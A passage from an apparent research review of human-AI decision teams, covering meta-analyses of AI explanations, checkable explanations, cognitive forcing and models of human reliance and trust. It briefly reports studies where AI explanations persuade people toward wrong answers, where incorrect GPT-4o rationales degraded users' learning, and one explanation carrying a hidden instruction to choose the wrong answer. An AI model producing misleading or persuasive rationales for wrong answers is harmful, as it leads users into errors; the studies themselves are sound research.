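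Adaptive explanations changed behaviour roughly as intended. When the AI was unsure, people agreed with it less often with adaptive explanations than with single-answer ones. On beer reviews, adaptive explanations also did better than single-answer ones when the AI was wrong, and better than two-answer ones when it was right. But team accuracy was no higher than when the AI displayed its confidence without an explanation.

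Bansal and colleagues offer two reasons. When the AI was confident, people had to notice the rare cases where it was wrong. When it was unsure, they had to find the right answer themselves, and doubting the AI isn't enough to find it.

The low-confidence cases probably mattered more, at least for reviews. In each review task, only one of the AI's eight errors came with high confidence, so catching it every time could have added at most two percentage points to team accuracy. The other seven were among the 25 low-confidence reviews, but the AI was right on the remaining 18. If an explanation makes people reject advice more often on these 25 without helping them choose which advice to reject, they will reject about five right recommendations for every two wrong ones.

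### How much better people could have done

The teams in this experiment did better than either the person or the AI alone, which most earlier teams had not. Guo and colleagues used the LSAT data to measure how much better the teams could have done, comparing participants with the ideal decision-maker from their framework. Participants had achieved only a small part of the possible improvement over the better of the person and the AI alone.

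As Bansal and colleagues had suspected, participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. The main loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little.

One weakness of this analysis is that the LSAT participants never gave an answer before seeing the advice, so Guo and colleagues had to model the person's own answer from how people answered each question. They also had only 20 questions. Their main results use the upper limit for the ideal decision-maker's score, but they reached the same conclusions using the lower limit.

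In their framework, an explanation such as a highlight or a feature weight depends only on the case and on what the AI does with it. An ideal decision-maker who already knows the case, the advice and how often the AI is right in such circumstances therefore learns nothing more from it. Real people can still benefit, because they overlook things and reason imperfectly, but such an explanation can only help them use information they could in principle have worked out already.

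Guo and colleagues recommend giving people information about when the AI's advice tends to be right. They think this is why stating the AI's accuracy worked so well in the hotel experiment, where it helped participants choose which advice to follow. A single accuracy figure is the same for every review, so it is not obvious how it could do that. Perhaps people compared it with how sure they felt about each review.

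### Pooling the experiments

Any one experiment may have used an unusual task or a poor explanation. A meta-analysis combines many experiments by converting each result into a standardised effect size, the difference between two conditions divided by the spread of participants' scores.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Teams did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64, but worse than the better of the person and the AI, with an effect size of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They found signs that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published, so the 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

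The average of −0.23 combines two kinds of experiment with very different results. Where people alone were more accurate than the AI, teams beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was more accurate, teams fell short of it by 0.54. One of the pooled papers used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate in each. People alone were 81% accurate at classifying birds, and the team reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and the team reached 69%, which was less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

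Explanations made no significant difference to team performance. The average effect, measured against the better of the person and the AI, was −0.25 for teams with explanations and −0.21 for teams without. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to focus less on explanations and more on who does which part of the task.

That advice goes further than the comparison can support, because the comparison is mostly between different experiments. Those with explanations may also have used harder tasks, weaker AI systems or less skilled participants, any of which could hide a benefit. The effect of explanations may also depend on the study's design. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a re-analysis of the same papers, links explanations to better results when participants received outcome feedback.

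Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, tests this more directly by comparing people who saw AI advice with explanations and people who saw the advice alone. It covers 33 studies of classification tasks, all of which assigned different people to different conditions. AI advice with explanations improved task performance by 0.52 compared with no advice, but by only 0.09 compared with advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

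An effect of 0.09 is very small. In the beer-review task, where participants' scores had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, it would be roughly half a percentage point. A single experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to detect it with 80% power, far more than any condition had in the study by Bansal and colleagues. Most studies are too small to distinguish an effect of this size from zero or from a slight harm, which may be one reason they seem to contradict each other.

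Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or from excluding participants after the fact.

| Risk of bias | Effect of adding explanations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Better studies found smaller benefits. Without the studies at high risk of bias, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The low-risk studies are compatible with a small benefit, but a large average benefit is very unlikely.

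The kind of explanation did not clearly matter either. The average effect was 0.11 for feature weights and similar methods, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only feature weights had a statistically significant benefit, but the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. Haag interprets this to mean that the fit between the explanation and the task matters more than the type. For instance, a counterfactual might help someone explore how a loan decision works but slow them down when they have to classify cases quickly. This is plausible, but Haag did not measure fit and so could not test it.

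Some of Haag's comparison groups saw the AI's confidence and others saw only its recommendation, so the pooled figure doesn't measure the effect of adding explanations when people already see the AI's confidence.

### What an average near zero can hide

Explanations can change how people use an AI's advice without changing the team's average accuracy. Suppose an AI is right on 800 of 1,000 cases. Without explanations, people follow 90% of its right advice and correct 40% of its errors, so they get 800 cases right. With explanations, they follow 93% of the right advice but correct only 28% of the errors. They still get 800 right, because they accept 24 more right recommendations and 24 more wrong ones.

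A study that measured only accuracy would show no effect. Whether the exchange is acceptable depends on the kinds of errors. If the AI's typical mistake is to miss a cancer, accepting 24 more of its mistakes could be far worse than rejecting 24 pieces of good advice that would only have spared some patients an extra scan.

Averaging over experiments can hide effects on accuracy too. As the previous section showed, the same change in behaviour can raise team accuracy when the AI is more accurate and lower it when the AI is less accurate, so the average effect in a meta-analysis that includes both could easily be close to zero.

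Neither Vaccaro and colleagues nor Haag can detect this pattern, because they pooled overall performance. Telling the two effects apart requires separate results for right and wrong advice, which Bansal and colleagues reported. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) did a broader analysis of this kind. They re-used ten datasets to test an alternative to advice, in which a person and an AI decide independently and a second person settles any disagreement. To explain why advice works less well than it could, they used two measures from signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people tell signal from noise.

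Both measures start from the switching rates in the previous section, here called the hit rate *H* for right advice and the false alarm rate *F* for wrong advice. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on a bell curve:

*discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

A *d′* of zero means that people accept wrong advice as often as right advice. A positive *c* means that they tend to reject advice, whether it is right or wrong. An explanation that exposes the AI's errors should raise *d′*, while one that only persuades should lower *c* without changing *d′*.

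Across the ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. This gives a *d′* of about 0.43, meaning they were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a *c* of about 0.63, meaning they were reluctant to change their minds. If they had lost that reluctance without becoming better at telling the two apart, they would have adopted about 58% of the right advice and 42% of the wrong advice. Their overall accuracy would still have risen by just over two percentage points, because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

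Four of the datasets included explanations, in 16 conditions altogether. If explanations generally worked by persuasion, *c* should have fallen in most of them, and if they worked by exposing errors, *d′* should have risen. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in either measure. In one of the datasets, dermatologists diagnosed the same skin lesions three times, first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with explanations too. They were no more accurate with the explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone, even though they had by then seen every lesion twice.

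These results count against both the idea that explanations always increase over-reliance and the idea that they usually reduce it. But they are not entirely new evidence, because half of the 16 conditions come from the review tasks of Bansal and colleagues. Different people did those tasks with and without the AI, so Berger and colleagues had to compare groups to estimate how often individuals changed their minds.

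### Older models and short sessions

Most of this evidence involves AI systems that are several years old. Lai and Tan used a simple word-based classifier, and Bansal and colleagues used RoBERTa, an early language model that could pick an LSAT answer but could not explain it. Vaccaro and colleagues' search for studies ended in June 2023, when few researchers had run controlled experiments with chatbots.

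Newer models can produce much better explanations, but they can also produce fluent arguments for wrong answers. The LSAT task came close to this, because the researchers had written a plausible argument for every wrong option. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations from a language model directly. Of the 80 participants who saw only the AI's prediction, 24 were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar among people who also saw a neutral explanation, and lower in both groups that saw explanations designed to persuade. This analysis was exploratory, but it gives no sign that more persuasive writing improves decisions.

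The sessions were also short. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, participants spent 13 minutes on the whole experiment and about 17 seconds on each review. An experiment that short can't show whether a clinician who uses the same software every day would gradually learn which explanations accompany its mistakes or stop reading the explanations after the first week.

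## Finding the conditions in which explanations help

Explanations add little to team accuracy on average, but in a few experiments they helped a lot. In most of these, people could use the explanation to check the AI's answer with less effort than working it out themselves.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh, often without noticing, whether advice is worth checking. They can accept a recommendation with no effort, do the task alone, or check the recommendation, using an explanation if there is one. If so, people will check more often when the explanation makes checking easy compared with doing the task, and when a right answer is worth more to them.

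On this account, many earlier explanations didn't help because they saved people no effort. People can easily judge whether a review is positive without highlights, and following an argument about an LSAT question can take as much work as answering it.

People do seem to save effort in this way. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed how 283 people used an AI that predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's, and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation didn't follow the instruction. That was the easiest case in the set, and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little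 reason to read on. Across all cases, they spent about 46% less time on the final choice when the AI agreed with them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes because they could vary the difficulty of the maze and of the explanation separately. Each maze had four exits, only one of which connected to the start. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. If the exit was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

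The first experiment had 340 participants. Half saw only the recommendation and half also saw the path. Some did mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, and others did mazes of 50 × 50.

| Maze | Reduction in over-reliance from showing the path | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

These figures are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. The path clearly reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes, where it also made people more accurate. But the intervals overlap a lot, so the evidence that the benefit grows with difficulty is weaker than the evidence that it exists in hard mazes.

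Another 170 people saw the path as written directions ("left, up, right" and so on). They over-relied more than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as people who saw no explanation. This is the clearest sign that effort matters, because the directions contained the same information as the highlighting but were harder to follow. In an exploratory follow-up, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but they received wrong advice only about 45 times in total, so the true rate of over-reliance could still be several percent.

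In a fourth experiment, people over-relied on the AI less when more money was at stake. The 114 participants earned 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. If an AI is wrong on one maze in five, catching every error is worth on average 0.2 cents per maze at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one.

The last experiment measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. In each round, 76 people chose between doing a maze with only the recommendation for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer. The offer changed after each choice, to find the point where the person valued both options equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for the highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for the highlighted path than for written directions.

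Mazes suit the theory unusually well because a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall is a complete proof, while few real explanations prove anything. Checking can also be harder at work than in a laboratory. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians had no time to read feature weights for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation.

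### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld go further in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Both had worked on the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. They compare the maze to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. For a single decision, they think it matters little whether the explanation describes how the AI really reached its answer.

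Explanations in the same format can let people check the answer to one question but not another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia saying that he was born in Ulm answers the question. But highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to show whether the review is positive.

Even a poor AI is useful if people can verify its advice. Fok and Weld imagine someone who labels images with 80% accuracy, helped by an AI that is right 10% of the time. If the explanations always reveal when the AI is right, the person can accept those answers and work out the rest alone, so the team's accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. A person who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55% with the same help.

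Often an explanation can expose bad reasoning without showing whether the AI's answer is right. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, its reasoning failed, but the exit it chose might still be correct, and the person has to solve the maze to find out. Feature weights have the same problem. They can reveal a gross error, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But the AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong diagnosis, and a user who spots a bad reason still has to make the diagnosis, because the AI's may be right anyway.

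It is harder to check that an option is the best than to check that it works. If an AI recommends the exit with the shortest route out of three, showing the path to that exit doesn't show that the other routes are longer. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to all three, though they didn't test this. Similarly, a doctor who sees only the case for the recommended drug can't tell from it whether another drug would be better. For some questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, nobody can check the answer when the decision is made.

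To support their theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification. They judged that it did in five cases, and all five teams reached complementarity. Of the other 24 teams, 21 did not reach it, and the remaining three also reached it without explanations. The pattern is strong, but they classified the explanations after the results were available, and the line between the groups isn't obvious. They counted written rationales for trivia questions as checkable, but not those for LSAT questions.

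A theory is useful to a designer only if it can identify a checkable explanation before the explanation has been shown to work. Designers can measure checkability in advance by timing how long people take to confirm or refute a recommendation with and without the explanation.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on two kinds of reasoning, using LSAT questions and RAVEN puzzles. In a RAVEN puzzle, people see a grid of shapes with one panel missing and choose the panel that completes the pattern.

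In the first experiment, 27 master's students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heat map of the image areas that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer at each stage.

| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
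| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which didn't make them any more accurate. The explanation also didn't help them catch the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. However, an experiment with 27 people could easily miss a modest benefit, and participants who had just reconsidered their answer may have been reluctant to reconsider it again.

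The second experiment avoided that problem by giving each form of support to a separate group of 20 students, who each solved ten puzzles. Students working alone got 24.6% right. The four groups with the AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Error recovery was 16.2% with written rationales and 37.5% with the AI's probability for each option, but the overall test for differences in recovery was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

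The LSAT experiment had 80 students, again with 20 per group and ten questions each. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, the probabilities and one set of rationales. Another group saw the expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right advice followed | Error recovery | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
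| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's written rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI was right on six of the ten questions, so the accuracy formula gives 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5% for the group with AI rationales. This was the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. People who saw only the AI's answer would have done better by accepting it every time.

This result is unusual because people shown the rationales did better both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. If the rationales had only persuaded people, error recovery would have fallen. The gain of 24 percentage points over the answer alone is also large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 20 people per group.

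The evidence on error recovery is weaker. It comes from the only four questions the AI got wrong. Each group made 80 decisions on these questions, and people recovered in 38 with AI rationales, 29 with expert explanations and 22 with the answer alone. The gap of nine between the two kinds of explanation could well be due to chance. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic, H(3) = 22.30, for differences in recovery and for differences in accuracy. Two different outcomes would hardly ever produce identical values, so one is probably a copying error.

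The researchers chose the questions to produce the 60% figure, so it also needs careful interpretation. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, the team would score 0.9 × 89.2% + 0.1 × 47.5% = 85%, which is worse than the AI alone. The team would outperform the AI only if the AI's accuracy were below about 81%. The rationales would still be worth showing to people who have to make the final decision, because the same calculation gives a team score of 59% when people see only the AI's answer. The experiment also had no group working without the AI, so it can't establish complementarity.

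Cohen and colleagues suggest that written rationales suit LSAT questions because both are in words, whereas a reader has to translate a description of a visual puzzle back into shapes. That fits the cost-benefit account, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the rationales for the puzzles, and for some of them the researchers had to tell it how many shapes there were. A model with better visual reasoning might have written more useful rationales. So the LSAT result shows that written rationales can help a lot with some tasks, but not which feature of the task or the rationale was responsible.

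### Showing the source

For factual claims, the simplest way to let people check an answer is to show them the document it came from. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written explanations add anything when people can already see the sources. In the study, 208 people evaluated an AI's verdicts on eight claims, four of which the AI had got wrong. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false, and one of the two documents behind its verdict showed that the claim distorted a quotation about badly sited windmills.

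Everyone could click to open the documents. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw why the AI was uncertain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. For each claim, participants chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

| | No explanation | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
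| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how people used the verdicts, but people who saw them read fewer of the sources, possibly because some treated the explanation as a summary. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations do not necessarily increase over-reliance when people have the evidence. But each group made only about 276 decisions on wrong verdicts, so the experiment could have missed a ten-percentage-point increase in over-reliance caused by verdict explanations.

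Participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other information. The experiment can't show how much the evidence improved those decisions, because no group went without it. It does suggest that where evidence is placed affects whether people open it. When AI systems in earlier studies linked to outside sources, people clicked the links only 10–28% of the time. Here, the documents were in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Participants had little to do except evaluate claims, so users of a real product would probably open fewer.

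### Wrong explanations for right advice

A language model can give the right answer with a bad explanation. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when it does. They asked 160 people, in four groups of 40, to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group worked alone, one saw only the AI's answer, one saw the answer with a correct explanation, and one saw it with an incorrect explanation.

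GPT-4o wrote both kinds of explanation. The incorrect ones mentioned things visible in the photograph but described the characteristics of a different style. The AI's answer was always right, so participants could have scored 100% by accepting it every time.

Incorrect explanations reduced team accuracy even though the AI's advice was always correct. Participants who had seen them also did worse when they classified six more buildings without the AI, and they were less able to describe what distinguished the styles. This later harm matters most where people are learning a job from the software or may have to work without it. Because the AI never gave wrong advice, the experiment can't show whether a bad explanation might sometimes help people reject a bad answer.

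Good explanations can also do harm when the advice is wrong. In a clinical task, *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written explanations with heat maps and scored how correct each explanation was. When the advice was wrong, people were 6.2% less accurate with written explanations than with heat maps. Written explanations with above-median correctness scores made people 10.1% more likely to accept wrong advice than no explanation did. Checking explanations for factual errors is necessary but doesn't make them safe, because an explanation can state accurate facts about a patient and still support the wrong diagnosis.

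### Learning from outcome feedback

In the maze experiments, participants practised with the AI and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right, so they could find out what an explanation looked like when the AI was wrong. Participants in most experiments don't get this chance.

The August 2026 version of *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* examines whether this matters by re-analysing the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Only ten had conditions with outcome feedback. Negative effects again mean that the team did worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone.

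| Teams with explanations | Number of effect sizes | Average effect | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Without feedback, teams with explanations clearly did worse than the better partner. With feedback, they did better than that partner on average, but the interval includes zero, so they may not have beaten it. The estimated difference between the two groups is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. When people saw no explanations, feedback made no clear difference, which fits the idea that feedback teaches people how to use explanations.

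However, no experiment in the set randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Researchers who provided feedback may also have chosen tasks on which people and the AI were more evenly matched. Bansal and colleagues did both, and their teams achieved complementarity with the AI's confidence alone. The association stayed in the same direction when the re-analysis adjusted for each of the other study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues recorded, but they may not have recorded everything that matters.

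In many jobs, feedback arrives late or never. A loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A designer can still give new users past cases with known outcomes, including some that the AI got wrong.

### Making people think before they see the advice

A designer can also change when people see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people usually form a general impression of whether the AI is competent instead of thinking about each explanation. They tried to interrupt this habit with "cognitive forcing", a technique from medicine, where checklists and deliberate pauses prompt doctors to reconsider a quick diagnosis.

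In one experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three cognitive forcing designs, people had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. People over-relied least on the AI when using the designs they found hardest and liked least. The designs also worked best for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they may be least helpful to the users who need them most.

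Reducing over-reliance doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that cognitive forcing also made people follow correct advice less often. By their account, it makes relying on the AI take more effort without making the answer easier to check.

Deciding first doesn't always reduce over-reliance either. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compare the AI's answer with the one the person has chosen or would probably choose. Over-reliance was 0.59 when people made a decision before seeing the explanation and 0.58 when they saw it immediately.

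Waiting 30 seconds on each of 50 cases a day adds up to 25 minutes, so the delay makes more sense for rare, serious decisions than for routine ones.

### Choosing what to show

A designer can start with a sample of the AI's mistakes and ask what a user would have to see to notice each one. The types of support below are in order of preference, starting with those that make checking easiest.

1. Show source evidence if a document, measurement or image settles the answer and people can read it faster than they could do the case themselves. Put it next to the recommendation. If the AI also writes a summary, check whether people stop opening the source.
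2. Show an explanation if people can test its steps against the case, as with a path through a maze or an argument about a short text. Try it out on wrong advice as well as right advice, since a gain on one can hide a loss on the other.
3. Show confidence if people can't check the answer but the AI's confidence is reliably lower when it is wrong. Test this on recent cases first. In the LSAT experiment, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and showing them didn't help.
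4. Show only the recommendation if none of these applies. An explanation that people can't use to check the answer takes time to read and may only make them more confident.
5. Show nothing if people decide better without the recommendation than with it.

If errors are serious enough to justify the extra time, the designer can also ask for the person's own decision first, which is worth testing separately.

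## Modelling how a person responds to advice

To fit an AI to its users, a designer first has to predict when they will follow its advice. A behaviour model estimates the probability that a person will do so, using some or all of these inputs: the case, the AI's recommendation, the explanation, the person's own judgement and their self-confidence. Some models predict the final decision instead, which is equivalent when there are only two options.

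The data usually come from two groups. One group works alone, which shows what people would decide without advice. The other group gets the AI's advice, and researchers record each recommendation and final decision. Some researchers also ask this second group for a judgement before showing the advice, though asking can change how people use the advice.

The simplest way to score a model of how people respond to advice is by how often it predicts their response correctly, but this accuracy means little without a baseline. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, so a model that always predicted they would follow it would have been right 69.5% of the time.

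Log loss is a stricter score because it also depends on the predicted probabilities. For each decision, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person did, so lower is better. If a model predicts an 80% chance that the person will follow the advice, it scores 0.22 when they do and 1.61 when they don't. A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.69.

### The threshold rule

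The simplest model, from Mahmood and colleagues, uses only self-confidence, *C*, and a threshold, τ:

- If *C* is above τ, the person keeps their own judgement.
- If *C* is at or below τ, the person follows the AI.

The threshold τ can vary between people and from moment to moment, so the designer can treat it as random. The chance that someone follows the AI is then the chance that τ is at least as high as their self-confidence, *C*. Suppose τ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8. Someone with a self-confidence of 0.65 follows the AI 75% of the time, someone at 0.75 follows it 25% of the time, and someone above 0.8 never does.

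Mahmood and colleagues' own experiment allows a rough check of the rule. They gave each of 130 people one of two AI systems to help classify photographs. On images where the researchers expected high self-confidence, one AI was 85% accurate and the other 64%. Under the rule, people keep their own answers on these images, so the difference shouldn't matter. Teams scored 81% with the better AI and 85% with the worse one, so the worse AI does not seem to have misled them.

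The rule worked less well on the other images. If people had always followed the AI on these images, they would have matched its accuracy, but they scored 57% with a 61%-accurate AI and 65% with a 70%-accurate one. In a pilot study, people working alone were right on 47% of such images. If people followed right and wrong advice equally often, these scores suggest that they followed it about three-quarters of the time. This estimate is rough because the pilot used different images and the researchers divided the images at the median self-confidence, which may not be anyone's actual threshold.

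*Mix and Match* (Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues, 2024) tested the threshold rule on data from three earlier experiments. The rule predicted 60.0% of final decisions about loans, 62.9% about diabetes and 73.6% about people's incomes. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, used the case, the AI's recommendation and its displayed confidence. It did about as well on loans (60.1%) and clearly better on diabetes (71.3%) and incomes (81.5%). The threshold rule does not account for the AI's confidence, the explanation or the person's past experience with the AI.

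### Following with a probability

Amin and colleagues kept the threshold but made following less certain. In their model, called confidence-gated probabilistic reliance, people above the threshold still keep their own judgement. Below it, they follow the AI with probability *r*:

*r = 1 − the AI's rate of disagreement with the person on cases where the person is confident*

If an AI contradicts someone on 20% of the cases they feel sure about, it will persuade them on 80% of the cases they feel unsure about.

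This changes the comparison between Systems A and B in the first section. The person felt sure on 60 of 100 cases and got 54 of those right, while A got 57 right and B got 48. If each case has two options and the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, A disagrees with the person on 14% of the sure cases and B on 26%. That makes *r* 0.86 for A and 0.74 for B. Team accuracy falls from 87% to 85.7% with A and from 91% to 87.6% with B. B is still the better teammate, but its lead shrinks from four percentage points to about two.

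Under this formula, an AI that made no errors would still lose some trust, because it would contradict the person on the six cases where the person is sure but wrong. That may be realistic when people never learn the right answer, but people who do learn it would presumably forgive an AI that turned out to be right.

Amin and colleagues tested AI systems on simulated people who behaved according to this model, so they did not measure how well the model predicts real people's choices. Studies of trust support the general idea that disagreement reduces reliance, but not the exact formula, in which reliance falls by one percentage point for each extra point of disagreement. The model also gives the same *r* for every unsure case, however confident the AI is. It applies this *r* from the first case, before the person has seen the AI disagree with them.

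### Trust that changes during a session

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used a hidden Markov model, in which a state that nobody can observe changes from step to step and affects what people do. Here the state is the person's trust in the AI, *z*. The model has three parts:

1. Initial trust: the probability of each level of *z* on the first case, given that case and the person's background.
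2. Change: the probability of moving to each level, given the previous level, the current case and what happened on the last one.
3. Decision: the probability of following the advice, given the current level, the current case and what happened on the last one.

"What happened" has four possible values, because the person either followed or rejected the advice and the advice was either right or wrong.

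To fit the model, the researchers had 245 people judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made 20 decisions with an AI that was right on 15 of them, and learned the correct answer each time. Everyone earned 10 points for a right answer, but some participants lost 5 points for a wrong one and others lost 20. A model with three levels of trust gave the best balance between fit and simplicity.

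The researchers then predicted the decisions of people whose data they had not used for fitting. The Markov model did better than logistic regression, two more flexible machine-learning models, a cost-benefit model and an existing formula for trust. The score gives equal weight to predicting when people follow advice and when they reject it, so a model couldn't do well by predicting that everyone always follows advice.

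The fitted model suggests that trust is steadier when the penalty for errors is larger. People at medium trust were then about four percentage points more likely to stay there. It is harder to explain why people at low trust who had just followed correct advice were 19 points more likely to remain at low trust than those who had just followed wrong advice. The researchers named the trust levels by how often people at each level followed the AI, so the hidden state may partly reflect something other than trust.

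This model needs the outcome of each decision before the next one is made, but a loan officer, for example, doesn't have it by then. It also leaves out the person's own judgement and self-confidence. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) uses data from 340 participants to model trust and self-confidence together, each as either high or low. *When To Seek Help* (2024) applies a model with two levels of trust to people supervising a robot, where reliance also depends on how complex the task is.

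### Advice that changes how people weigh information

In the models so far, the person's own judgement is fixed, and the AI's answer either replaces it or does not. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) instead models the advice as changing how the person weighs the facts of the case.

The model starts with a person who judges whether a patient has diabetes by adding up features such as age and blood glucose, each multiplied by a weight. A positive total means "diabetes" and a negative one means "no diabetes". When the AI gives a recommendation, every weight shifts:

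*new weight = old weight ± AI confidence × δ*

The sign is plus if the AI recommends "diabetes" and minus if it recommends "no diabetes". Each feature has its own δ. The δs are all positive for someone inclined to trust the AI and negative for someone inclined to do the opposite of what it recommends.

Suppose a person's total for a patient is −0.20, and the δ values multiplied by the patient's features add up to 0.30. If the AI recommends "diabetes" with 90% confidence, the total rises by 0.27, to 0.07, and the person changes their answer. At 60% confidence, it rises by 0.18, to −0.02, and the person keeps their answer.

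The model handles other kinds of support with small changes. If people decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, the model uses one set of δ values for when the AI agrees with them and another for when it disagrees. If people see which features mattered to the AI but not its recommendation, the model takes a weighted average of a judgement based on the highlighted features and one based on the rest. The weight on the first judgement is a single number between 0 and 1.

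The researchers estimated the usual weights from 53 people working alone. Another 149 people each made 30 decisions with one of three kinds of support. The researchers used half of each person's decisions to estimate that person's δ and the other half to test the predictions.

| What people saw | Nudge model | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and confidence immediately | 80.0% | 76.8% |
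| Recommendation after their own decision | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| Highlighted features only | 71.5% | 72.8% |

The advantage is modest, and it disappears when people see only highlighted features. The nudge model is more useful when data are scarce. It starts with a general model of how people judge these cases, so it needs only a few decisions from each new person. Logistic regression, by contrast, got much worse with less data.

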